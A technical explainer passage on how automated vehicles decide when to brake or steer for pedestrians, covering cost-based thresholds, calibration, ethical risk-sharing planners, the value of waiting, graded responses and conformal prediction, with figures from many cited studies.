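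Doubling the probabilities adds 593 units of loss, or 12%. The car makes 1,993 more needless stops and avoids seven more collisions. Halving them adds 814 units, or 17%, because 14 more people are hit. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a survey, uses the term calibration fixed decision loss for the extra loss from trusting wrong probabilities in one decision. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) likewise measures miscalibration by the payoff a decision maker loses.

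If the system overstates probabilities by a factor of k, it brakes for some people it should have left alone, and the loss for each is at most 1 − 1/k times the loss from a needless stop. If it understates them by the same factor, it fails to brake for some people it should have stopped for, and the loss for each can reach k − 1 times that amount. For a factor of ten, these limits are 0.9 and 9. The limits per person favour overstating, but a system that overstates makes its smaller mistake much more often than one that understates makes its larger mistake, because far more pedestrians have a tiny chance of stepping out than a moderate one.

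The most harmful errors in predicted risk are much larger than a factor of two. In Li and colleagues' simulated towns, 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero hit someone when the car relied on its own sensors. If each hit counts as a loss of 200 units, the average loss per path would be about 14 units without braking, against less than 1 with braking.

As *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) points out, a predictor that always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. It would give 0.63% for each of the 6,000 pedestrians, so the car would brake for everyone, at a total cost of 5,962. Both miscalibrated systems have lower total costs. This case shows that a perfectly calibrated predictor does not always lead to better decisions than a miscalibrated one, a question raised in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*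 (2025).

Some calibration errors don't change the decision. If the threshold is 0.5%, the car brakes whether the predictor states 80% or the true probability of 40%. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) uses this idea to define decision calibration. The developer picks a set of loss functions, which rate how bad each outcome is for each action. The predictor is decision-calibrated for that set if a user with any of those loss functions can correctly calculate the average loss from their decisions using the forecasts alone. For a car with one threshold, the forecasts only need to be right on average among the people it brakes for and among the people it doesn't. If the forecasts for the people it brakes for average 2%, about 2% of them should step out.

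This requirement is weaker than full calibration, and a predictor can meet it while still making errors within each group. But it guarantees that the car could not do better by switching its action for either whole group. A developer could advertise a predictor as calibrated for cost ratios from, say, 100 to 1,000, and a car maker could check whether its own ratio lies in that range.

The usual calibration tests are too coarse for a threshold as low as 0.5%. Expected calibration error with ten equal bins groups all forecasts from 0 to 10% together. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) treats an audit as estimating the calibration error to within a fixed margin, from samples of forecasts and outcomes. A margin of one percentage point would be twice the threshold. To check with 95% confidence that a 0.5% forecast is within 0.25 percentage points of the true rate, engineers need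 about 3,060 people who all received roughly that forecast, of whom only about 15 would step out.

### Whose costs count

Nobody has measured the ratio of 200, and people can reasonably dispute it. The Department of Transportation's estimates equate 901 lives with $8.2 billion, which implies about $9.1 million per life saved. Monfort and Mueller's curve puts the risk of death at 8% at 50 km/h, so an unbraked collision at that speed costs about $765,000, counting only deaths. At a ratio of 200, a needless emergency stop would cost about $3,800. If the real figure were $100, the threshold would be about 1 in 7,650.

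A 0.5% threshold would make the car brake hard for people who are almost certainly staying put, and it leaves out some costs. If one needless stop in 100 led to a rear-end crash with a cost of 100 units, C_FA would double and so would the threshold, to 1%. Drivers who switch the system off after too many false alarms also remove its protection from everyone they later meet, and C_FA doesn't include that loss because it covers only a single stop.

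However, any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of failing to step in and the harm of stepping in needlessly, so a designer who refuses to state that ratio has chosen one anyway. Disagreement about the ratio also affects only some decisions. If one side favours a ratio of 100 and the other 1,000, their thresholds are about 1% and 0.1%, and they disagree only about pedestrians whose probability lies in between.

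The objection that the two errors fall on different people is harder to answer. A false alarm affects the car's occupants and whoever is following, while a missed harm falls almost entirely on the pedestrian, who did not choose the car or its settings and gets no benefit from the journey. Adding up the harms as if one person bore them all ignores this, and the people with the most influence over the threshold have reason to set it high. If a manufacturer gave a pedestrian's injuries a tenth of their weight, C_M would fall from 200 to 20 and the threshold would rise to 4.8%. The system would then not step in for a pedestrian with a 4% chance of stepping out, who would face an expected harm of 8 units so that the occupants could avoid an expected harm of 1.

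One reply is that most people are sometimes in the car and sometimes on the kerb, so a rule that minimises total harm serves nearly everyone over a lifetime. This argument is weaker for children and for people who never travel by car. The opposite position is that no number of jolted passengers can outweigh one serious injury. That would put the threshold at zero, and the car would stop whenever anyone was near the road. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and any moving vehicle has to accept some risk to avoid it.

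A single threshold also treats people unequally. At 50 km/h, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 74% chance of serious injury for a 72-year-old and 55% for a 42-year-old, the sample's average age. When the probability is just below a 0.5% threshold, the 42-year-old has a 0.27% risk of serious injury and the 72-year-old a 0.37% risk. Equalising the risk would require a lower threshold for older people, so the car would have to estimate age and act on it.

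Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who argue that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save. In most driving, the public would instead be deciding how bad a needless intervention is compared with a missed one. That decision is less dramatic than choosing a victim, but it applies on every street.

### Planners that share out risk

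Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to build fairness into the choice of path. Their planner generates many possible paths, and for each one estimates the risk R to every road user, which is the collision probability times the expected harm. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a curve for serious injury that depends on speed, mass and the angle and place of impact. It leaves out age and gender. The planner then adds up weighted costs for risk, comfort and progress, and takes the cheapest path. The risk cost has four parts:

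| Principle | What the planner calculates |
|---|---|
| Bayes | The average risk over all road users |
| Equality | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| Maximin | The greatest possible harm to anyone, whatever its probability, raised to a power γ ≥ 1 |
| Responsibility | A deduction for risk to road users who caused the danger |

These principles can lead to different decisions. Suppose a pedestrian has a 0.2% chance of stepping out in front of a car at 50 km/h, and a van is following too closely. If the car keeps its speed, the pedestrian's risk is 0.2% × 0.55 = 0.11%. If it brakes hard, the van has a 5% chance of hitting it, which would cause a harm of 0.02 each to the passenger and the van driver, so each bears a risk of 0.1%.

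| | Keep speed | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.037% | 0.067% |
| Average difference | 0.073% | 0.067% |
| Greatest harm (γ = 1) | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The Bayes principle, which is the expected-cost rule, favours keeping speed, while equality narrowly favours braking. Maximin overwhelmingly favours braking. Because it ignores probability, its term is 0.55, about 1,500 times the Bayes term, so with equal weights it would decide almost every case by itself. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced the exponent γ to shrink this term, and setting γ to 10 reduces it to 0.0025. But the exponent also determines how much a remote chance of a terrible injury counts, so choosing it raises the same dispute as choosing the cost ratio.

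The equality term can make the planner choose a path that is worse for one person and better for nobody. For example, two road users might face risks of 0.2% and 0.1% on one path and 0.2% each on another. With equal weights, the Bayes and equality terms add up to 0.25% for the first path and 0.20% for the second, so the planner chooses the second. This happens because slightly raising the safest person's risk reduces the average difference in risk by twice as much as it increases the average risk, however many people there are. To avoid this levelling down, the equality weight has to be less than half the Bayes weight.

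Responsibility changes the threshold. If the planner counts only half the risk to a pedestrian who crosses illegally, C_M halves and the threshold doubles to 1%. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage people from relying on self-driving cars to stop when they step into the road. They concede that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. A child who chases a ball into the road would be hard to classify too.

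The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk, and it takes a path above that limit only if no other is available. For one pedestrian, dividing the limit by the harm gives a probability threshold, so a limit of 0.27% at 50 km/h again gives a threshold of about 0.5%. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* proposes setting the limit by weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do for medicines. Once someone has set it, the planner no longer considers the drawbacks of a false alarm while driving.

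Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk. They weighted the terms equally and left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks, the ethical planner clearly lowered those to other road users, particularly pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risks were similar. The benefit was smaller in the few simulated accidents, where total harm to other road users was similar under both planners. The team left the weights and the cap for society to settle.

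Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) summarise the debate as a charge that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that these principles conflict in some situations. They also object that the planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. A driver with the car in their blind spot is in more danger than the car's sensors indicate, because the driver does not know the car is there.

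Their planner therefore estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. In 683 simulated junction, merging and highway scenarios, the version that balanced everyone's risk raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a version that minimised only the car's own risk. The size of the gain is tentative because the team set the other road users' uncertainty by hand and those road users did not react to the car. A third version, which minimised only the risk to others, had the highest total risk of the three because it put so much of the danger on the car's own passengers.

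## Should the system act now or wait for better evidence?

A protective system should wait for better evidence as long as a later intervention would still prevent the collision. Beyond that point, every moment of waiting increases the speed of a possible impact, so waiting is worthwhile only if the danger is unlikely and the evidence is about to improve. The threshold rule left out the option of waiting because it compared braking now with never braking. In practice, a car's system updates the decision many times a second, each time with a slightly better forecast and slightly less distance to stop.

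### What 0.3 seconds costs

Suppose the car in the running example is 14.8 m from the standing pedestrian, which is exactly its stopping distance. If it brakes now, it stops in time. If it waits 0.3 s, it travels another 4.2 m before braking and, if the pedestrian steps out, hits them at 29 km/h.

A car that starts braking t seconds too late hits at a speed of √(2avt), where v is its initial speed and a its deceleration, so the first tenth of a second of delay adds the most to the impact speed. The table keeps the earlier harm values of 1 unit for a needless emergency stop and 200 for a collision at 50 km/h, scaled to lower speeds with Monfort and Mueller's injury curve. The last column assumes that waiting would reveal for certain whether the person will step out, and shows how likely that must be for the car to brake at once anyway.

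| Wait | Distance used up | Speed at impact | Harm | Brake at once above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 17 km/h | 21 | 4.6% |
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 24 km/h | 37 | 2.6% |
| 0.3 s | 4.2 m | 29 km/h | 57 | 1.7% |
| 0.35 s (the step itself) | 4.9 m | 32 km/h | 69 | 1.4% |

For a wait of 0.3 s, the expected loss is 1 − p from braking at once and 57p from waiting. These are equal at p = 1/58, or about 1.7%. The threshold rule gave 0.5%, so being able to look again more than triples the probability at which the car should brake.

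Real evidence is less clear. Suppose that after 0.3 s the system recognises 90% of the people who are about to step out, perhaps because they shift their weight, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then brakes only for the people it has flagged. The expected cost of waiting is

p × (0.9 × 57 + 0.1 × 200) + (1 − p) × 0.05

| Chance of stepping out | Never brake | Brake now | Wait 0.3 s, then decide |
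|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 2% | 4.00 | 0.98 | 1.48 |

Waiting is the best choice when the probability that the pedestrian will cross is between about 0.04% and 1.3%. It helps most at 0.5%, where braking now and driving on have equal expected losses. The gain depends on the quality of the new evidence. With the much higher error rates of Ashayer and colleagues' crossing predictor on PSI 2.0, the expected loss from waiting at 0.5% would be 0.81 units, only a fifth less than from braking now.

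Lefèvre, Bajcsy and Laugier (2013), in *Probabilistic Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems*, built a system that does a version of this calculation while driving. Every 0.2 s, it predicts its possible next observations and how much they would lower the expected loss from its decision. It postpones the decision only if it expects those observations to help and waiting would not reduce its chance of avoiding the collision. This rule is stricter than the calculation above, which allows a slower collision in exchange for fewer needless stops.

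In simulations of a junction where another car either obeyed a stop sign or ran it, postponing decisions cut false alarms from 6.5% to 3.9% of the 300 harmless cases, and the system still avoided 81.2% of the 250 collisions. All the remaining false alarms came when waiting would have helped but was too dangerous. The software ran at 1.5 updates a second, too slow for observations that arrived five times a second.

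Waiting often adds little evidence when a collision is still several seconds away. When a collision was more than 5 s away, one collision-avoidance system postponed only about 10% of its decisions, mostly because another 0.2 s would not have shown whether the other driver meant to stop. The share peaked at 36% around 4 s and fell to zero between 3 and 2 s, when waiting would have been informative but unsafe. Waiting can also add little to pedestrian forecasts. Vinkestijn and You's predictor barely improves between 3 and 2 s before the event, and a car at 50 km/h covers 14 m in that second.

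### The last point to brake and the last point to steer

Conventional automatic emergency braking (AEB) waits without calculating the benefit of waiting. It relies on time to collision, which is the time left before impact if both road users keep their course and speed. The last point to brake is the shortest distance from which full braking can still avoid the collision, and the last point to steer is the shortest distance from which swerving can.

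Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows roughly in proportion to speed, so at higher speeds a driver can still swerve after it is too late to stop. In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues simulated a compact car approaching a crossing pedestrian at 50 km/h. Braking could avoid the collision until the car was 13.2 m away, and steering could avoid it until 11.3 m. An automatic emergency braking system that waits until the driver can do neither starts braking 1.9 m too late, so at the study's deceleration of 10 m/s² the car would hit the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

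In *Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems*, Jansson, Johansson and Gustafsson (2002) argued that never intervening wrongly matters more than avoiding every collision, partly because the driver remains responsible. Their software tracks each object, calculates a probability distribution for its position relative to the car over the next 1.5 s, and uses this to calculate the probability that the two will overlap. It brakes only when that probability is one no matter what the driver does. In tests with an inflatable car, a Volvo prototype reduced its speed by 10 to 17 km/h from initial speeds of 30 to 70 km/h.

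The long wait gives the system evidence about the driver as well as the other road user. An attentive driver would normally have braked or steered by then, so doing neither suggests that the driver has not noticed the danger. But waiting does not remove detection errors. The prototype still sometimes triggered wrongly when driven in real traffic with its braking disabled, apparently because of false targets and bad measurements.

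Jansson and Gustafsson (2008), in *A framework and automotive application of collision avoidance decision making*, handled uncertain measurements by drawing many random samples of the possible situation. While the car is moving, the system uses these samples to estimate the risk of a wrong intervention and the consequences of different actions. Brännström, Sandblom and Hammarstrand (2013), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Decision-Making in Collision Avoidance Systems*, added an estimate of whether the driver would also judge the situation critical. If so, the system intervenes earlier. An intervention that the driver accepts does less harm, so the threshold for acting can be lower.

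Rules that make automatic emergency braking (AEB) wait can cause it to brake too late to avoid a crash. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025), a study from the car-parts maker Bosch, simulated 925 real German crashes in which the front of a car hit the side of another car or a bicycle. The simulated AEB brakes when it predicts a collision less than 1.25 s away, the car has reached the last point to brake, the driver is not accelerating hard and the driver can no longer swerve. With one camera and one radar, it avoided 36% of the crashes. It braked too late in 14.5% of cases because it waited for the last point to steer, and in 28% because the road was unexpectedly slippery. Without the steering condition, and with the road's true grip known, it avoided 62%. Every simulated case was a crash, so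 the study does not measure how many false alarms the steering condition prevents.

Early triggers can produce many false alarms. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a report on an entry to a simulated driving challenge, describes a first version of the braking system that triggered at least 1 s before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions. It also triggered in 29 of 46 runs without a collision, mainly because the boxes the software drew around parked cars stuck out into the car's planned path.

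In *BLInD*, Pegado, Hire and colleagues (2026) at the self-driving company Wayve tried to keep the last-point-to-steer idea without waiting until no escape is physically possible. They trained a small network to predict ten plausible paths for the driver's own car over the next 2 s, based on its recent speed, curvature and indicators. The system triggers only if all ten lead to a collision.

| Paths that must all collide | Score on 228 collision scenarios | False triggers in about 98,000 harmless samples |
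|---|---|---|
| One, at constant speed and turn rate | 100% | 1.51% |
| Five, covering a wide range of turns | 34.7% | 0.65% |
| Ten, from the trained network | 98.7% | 0.06% |

When the paths covered everything the car could do, the system missed most of its chances to intervene, because at least one path nearly always avoided a collision. Limiting the paths to what drivers actually do prevented this. The test used the recorded future movements of everyone else, so it covers uncertainty about the driver but not about the pedestrian.

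Some systems wait for the pedestrian to come closer or for the sensors to confirm what they see. Esquer and colleagues let their system act only when a pedestrian was within 1 m of the car's path, roughly the distance a pedestrian needs to stop. The person in the running example is on that boundary. Pan and colleagues' last-resort brake, which usually waits for several scans, gave a command in 99.95% of avoidable collisions with a vehicle braking ahead, but in only 75.8% of those with road users crossing its path, who may be in the way for too few scans. The experimental car in Tempe suppressed its braking for one second in such situations.

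### Graded responses

Responses milder than full braking can begin on weaker evidence, because they do less harm if they prove needless. In the table, the car responds before the pedestrian steps out and also brakes fully 0.2 s after the step. If it only braked then, it would hit the pedestrian at 32 km/h, causing 69 units of harm. The harm values for needless responses are illustrative guesses, on a scale where a needless full emergency stop counts as 1.

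| Response before the step | Speed at impact | Harm avoided | Cost if needless | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime the brakes, halving the delay to 0.1 s | 27 km/h | 22 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| Ease off to 40 km/h in advance | 20 km/h | 42 | 0.05 | 0.12% |
| Brake at 4 m/s² from the last point to brake | 22 km/h | 38 | 0.1 | 0.27% |
| Brake fully from the last point to brake | Car stops in time | 69 | 1 | 1.4% |

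Priming builds pressure in the brakes without slowing the car, so passengers barely notice if the prediction was wrong. Easing off by mistake is only slightly more disruptive, but slowing from 50 to 40 km/h at 1 m/s² takes nearly 3 s, so the car has to start while its forecasts are still poor. Partial braking can wait longer, and if the person stays put, the car can release the brakes after a third of a second, when it has slowed by about 5 km/h.

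A needless warning mostly just irritates the driver, and how much a warning helps depends on the driver. In *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) tested two production cars approaching a stationary dummy car on a track. The warning typically sounded about 1 s before automatic emergency braking began, which probably leaves a surprised driver too little time to stop without help.

Steering can avoid a pedestrian when it is too late for the car to stop, but a needless swerve may hit a cyclist or an oncoming car. The threshold for steering therefore depends on who else is nearby. Brännström, Coelingh and Sjöberg (2014), in *Decision-making on when to brake and when to steer*, designed an algorithm that chooses between braking and steering based on the vehicles' speeds, the other vehicle's sideways offset, and any other obstacles.

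Cellina and colleagues also compared automatic emergency braking (AEB) with adaptive cruise control, a comfort function that slows the car for traffic ahead. Cruise control began braking gently at widely varying times, occasionally more than 3.6 s before the predicted collision, and braked hard only at around 1 s, if still necessary. AEB went from gentle to hard braking almost at once. Cruise control stopped the car in nearly every test, with some failures from 80 km/h, while AEB stopped it every time below 40 km/h and less reliably above that. But a stationary car in the lane is easy to forecast, so the result does not establish that cruise control would work for a person at the kerb.

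Zimmermann and colleagues simulated a graded system on their 925 crashes. Radio messages from the other vehicle triggered partial braking at 4 m/s², and the car's own sensors triggered full braking at 9 m/s² if still needed. The two stages avoided 88% of the crashes when partial braking could start 2 s before the predicted collision, and 76% when it could start only 1.25 s before. Adding four radars to the car raised the share of crashes that AEB avoided only from 36% to 39%. The simulation assumes that every vehicle transmits its position and every message arrives, so real gains would be smaller.

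The case for gentle responses is weaker if they are not safe. Suppose one needless partial braking in 100 causes a rear-end crash that does 100 units of harm. The expected harm from each needless partial braking rises from 0.1 to 1.1, and the threshold for partial braking rises from 0.27% to 2.8%. If full braking caused such crashes equally often, its threshold would also be 2.8%, so partial braking would no longer justify acting on weaker predictions. A car that can see behind it could use the low threshold only when nobody is following closely.

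Small delays also add up. With a threshold of 0.05%, a car on a busy street might respond to almost everyone, and slowing for each of them would amount to a lower speed limit. Someone could also take the slowing as a sign that the car will yield, and step into the road as it speeds up again.

A system can also respond less strongly when it is less certain. *Gating Before Commitment* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) describes a system that checks a car's planned manoeuvre against a language model's estimate of other vehicles' intentions. The first version counted an answer of "uncertain" as half a conflict, which caused all nine false triggers in 5.9 minutes of ordinary driving. In the second version, an uncertain answer could raise only an advisory, and false triggers fell from 1.54 to 0.34 a minute. That is still about 20 an hour, and the team had only five recorded failures to test whether the system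 still caught real ones.

### Planning for several futures

One of the two planners that Bouzidi and colleagues tested uses contingency planning, which prepares for several futures and delays committing to one. The software plans a short first stretch that suits every future it considers, then a separate continuation for each. The car gathers evidence while driving the shared stretch and commits to one continuation at the branching time. *CoPlanner* (2025) chooses a plan by adding the penalty for the shared stretch to the average penalty for the continuations.

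Suppose the car in the running example is 25 m from the pedestrian and can either drive on or brake at 8 m/s². If it holds its speed, it must choose within 0.73 s, when it reaches the last point at which it can brake in time. If it slows at 3 m/s² before choosing, it can wait about 1.5 s, by which time it is travelling at 33 km/h. Gentle braking thus roughly doubles the time available for gathering evidence.

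If the branching time is too early, the plan relies on information the car may not yet have. If it is too late, the car drives too cautiously because the shared part of the plan has to suit conflicting futures for longer. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes some planners that wait to branch until the predicted futures become distinguishable, and others that calculate the last moment at which every future still has a safe continuation. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) allows several branching times, because one road user's intention may become clear before another's.

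A car can also act to gather information. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey of methods for planning with hidden information, describes a simulated car that does not know whether a pedestrian intends to cross, or whether the pedestrian is reckless or cautious. Its plan includes actions that reveal the pedestrian's intention when that information is worth the delay.

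Other planners choose a single path that must work across many futures. The planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates a set of possible futures and limits the average danger in the worst of them. If the pedestrian steps out in two of 100 futures and the limit applies to the worst five, those two make up 40% of the average. In tests on Waymo and Argoverse 2 recordings, this planner did better than the competing methods on safety, efficiency and comfort. The planner in *RiskWorld* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the current path unless the forecast shows added risk and another path is clearly better. It had the lowest collision rate 3 s ahead among the methods compared, but the test used recorded traffic that could not react to the car.

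These methods can prepare only for futures the predictor supplies. If a pedestrian has a 0.5% chance of stepping out and the planner samples 20 futures, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes the step. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) avoids this by considering every position other road users could reach. The car follows its preferred plan only while a safe fallback exists for all those positions, and otherwise switches to the fallback it has prepared. To limit the number of positions, the planner assumes that people obey traffic rules, so the fallback may not cover a pedestrian who steps out where they should not.

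## What can a system rely on when its probabilities are unreliable?

When a predictor's probabilities are unreliable, a system can use a record of the predictor's past errors or assume the worst that other people might reasonably do. Conformal prediction uses past errors to draw regions that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 95%, however poor the predictor is. Worst-case rules, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, keep a car far enough from other road users to cope with any behaviour within fixed limits. Both approaches are weakest for pedestrians at the kerb, whose dangerous behaviour is rare and often breaks the rules of the road.

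### Regions from past errors

Suppose a network forecasts where pedestrians will be in 2 s, and engineers have 99 recordings that they did not use for training. They calculate the regions as follows:

1. For each recording, measure the distance between the forecast position and the real one.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 95th smallest, say 1.3 m.
4. Draw a circle of radius 1.3 m around every new forecast.

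A circle around the predicted position will contain the person's real position at least 95% of the time if its radius is the 95th smallest of 99 past prediction errors. The proof depends only on ranking. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This condition is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change the probabilities. With n past errors and a permitted failure rate α, the radius is the error in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) sets out this rule for a robot that balances on a ball. A worse predictor gets larger circles, but the guarantee still holds.

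Higher coverage needs more data because the failure rate α cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past prediction errors. Coverage of 99.5% therefore requires n to be at least 199. Each circle also covers only one moment. The simplest way to cover N moments together is to divide α by N, which makes every circle larger.

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) built a planner that keeps a car out of the circles around pedestrians' predicted positions. It finds a path around them, drives the first step, then forecasts and plans again. They tested it at a simulated junction where four pedestrians walked at random speeds to random destinations. They trained the predictor on 1,000 recorded runs and measured its errors on another 1,500. A 95% guarantee over 30 time steps required 99.83% coverage at each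 step, so the radius for each step was the second largest of the 1,500 errors at that step.

The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 test runs, and the guarantee allowed five. This result supports the guarantee less than it seems to, because the planner could relax the distance rule when it had no other solution, and the team used the smallest radius when several were available for the same horizon. In another simulation, 498 of 500 test cases stayed inside every circle, although the method guaranteed only 95%. Dividing α across time steps tends to make the circles larger than necessary.

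Fixed circles cannot adjust if people start to behave differently. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, changed the radius as the system ran. The system keeps a failure allowance δₜ and updates it after each forecast:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target failure rate, γ is a step size, and eₜ is 1 if the real position fell outside the circle and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the allowance by 0.0095, which enlarges the circle, and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so it takes 19 hits to undo one miss. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches 5% even if behaviour changes, but the circle grows only after someone has fallen outside it.

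Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee 1,000 times per setting. The planner found a path in only 81% to 84% of runs, but when it did, the drone avoided the frisbee 99% to 100% of the time. With a method that assumed prediction errors follow a bell curve, the planner found a path in 97% to 98% of runs and the drone never hit the frisbee, though it stayed 1.6 to 1.8 times as far away. The team attributed their planner's failures to find a path to sudden jumps in the size of the circles around the frisbee's predicted positions.

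### Warnings with a bounded share of misses

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies the ranking argument to driver warnings, using only dangerous cases. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 situations that turned out to be dangerous, along with the predictor's safety score for each. The system warns the driver unless a new situation scores as safer than at least 95 of the 99. A new dangerous situation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and the system stays silent only for the five safest places, so it misses at most 5% of dangerous situations.

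This calculation doesn't use safe cases, so the limit on misses holds whether danger occurs once in ten cases or once in a million. This avoids the base-rate errors that affect ordinary probabilities.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recordings from Boston and Singapore, using an existing trajectory predictor. They counted a case as dangerous if another road user came within a set distance, and each run had 50 to 70 such cases. The rate of missed dangers stayed within the guaranteed limit, and the system warned in well under 1% of safe cases. But if one case in 10,000 is dangerous, even a 0.5% false warning rate produces more than 50 false warnings for each correct one.

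The limit on misses also holds for a useless predictor. In a robot-grasping test, Luo and colleagues replaced the predictor's score with random numbers. The system still caught the promised share of failed grasps, but only by also warning in 90% to 95% of the successful ones. Ashayer and colleagues' crossing predictor is better than chance at separating crossers from others (a d′ of 1.16), but catching 95% of the people who step out would still mean braking for about 69% of those who do not.

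One missed danger may also make another more likely. Luo and colleagues note that this matters little to a driver who will meet few dangerous situations, but more to a company with a large fleet, which could have many failures at once. They saw no sign of misses clustering in their data, since the miss rate varied little between random splits.

### Adjusting the action itself

A car does not need to know where everyone will go, only whether its own driving is safe enough. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore skipped the prediction regions and adjusted how boldly the system acts. A single number, λ, sets the boldness, and after each step the system updates it:

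λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the loss from the last action on a scale from 0 to 1, ε is the average loss that the designer will accept, and η is the learning rate. If the loss was above the target, the system becomes more cautious. If it was below, the system becomes bolder. The average loss after t steps is at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t

where λ_safe is a setting cautious enough to bring the average loss down to the target within K steps. The proof makes no assumption about how people behave, except that such a setting exists. Suppose the system starts 1 unit bolder than λ_safe, η is 0.1 and K is 10. After 1,000 steps, the average loss can exceed the target by at most two percentage points, but after 100 steps by as much as 20.

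Lekeufack and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot crossing a busy university plaza, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The system adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, aiming for an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. They compared it with a planner that used adaptive conformal regions like those of Dixit and colleagues.

| Planner | Time to cross | Closest approach | Collision |
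|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Adaptive regions, three learning rates | 25–27 s | 0.08–0.80 m | Yes, every time |
| Adjusts the action, lowest learning rate | 20 s | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Adjusts the action, three higher rates | 16–17 s | 1.1–1.3 m | No |
| Always at its most cautious | Never arrived | 2.3 m | No |

The adaptive regions grew whenever the predictor was wrong about anyone, including people far from the robot, which often left the robot with nowhere to go. Sometimes it stood still and a recorded pedestrian walked into it. A method that adjusts the robot's action instead doesn't respond to prediction errors that don't affect the robot's path.

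The evidence comes from one scene, and whether the robot collided depended on the learning rate. The guarantee also covers only an average, so the robot could come within 1.1 m of someone and still meet a 2 m target. A car cannot learn this way from collisions because it must prevent even the first one. It would need a loss that rises well before a collision, such as one based on the distance to the nearest person, but people are often close to cars on ordinary streets when nothing is wrong.

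### Coverage and the person who steps out

A prediction region with 95% coverage can miss every pedestrian who steps into the road. Suppose that one in 200 pedestrians at the kerb steps out, and the predictor cannot tell in advance which ones will. A region that includes only the pavement then has 99.5% coverage but misses everyone who steps out. For coverage above 99.5%, the region has to include the road in front of all 200. Choosing a coverage level therefore amounts to choosing an intervention threshold, and it requires the same judgement about how bad a missed intervention is compared with an unnecessary one.

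Like calibration, coverage can hold on average and fail for a group such as children. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which uses conformal regions to keep a robot away from moving objects, states that its guarantee holds on average over trajectories, not for a particular scene. It adds that the robot may be unable to respond to a region even when the region is correct.

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) cites a proof that no finite set of past cases can guarantee coverage in each individual situation unless the region includes every possible outcome. It instead divides situations into groups and calculates a separate radius for each. Separate radii for adults and children would give both 95% coverage if the car can tell them apart and the engineers have enough recordings of children. Grouping by appearance cannot separate people who will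 step out from people who look the same but will not.

A sample of past errors can also be unrepresentative by chance. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) repeatedly drew 1,000 past errors from recorded traffic and used each draw to calculate a region meant to cover 90% of new errors. Coverage averaged 90%, but only 55% of the draws reached 90%. A car maker calibrates once and uses the result for its whole fleet, so it depends on a single draw. Corrections that make a single draw very likely to reach at least 90% coverage enlarged the region's radius by 3% to 12%.

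### Changed streets and reacting people

All these regions depend on new cases resembling the old ones. The same 2026 paper tested what happens when they don't, using forecasts of vehicles' positions 6 s ahead that assumed each would keep its speed and heading. A radius based on vehicles driving straight covered 90% of them but only 67% of turning vehicles. Changing cities mattered much less, since 90% of vehicles were within 23.9 m of their forecast position in one city and within 23.7 m in the other. At least for this crude predictor, unusual behaviour in a familiar city can therefore reduce coverage more than a move to an unfamiliar city.

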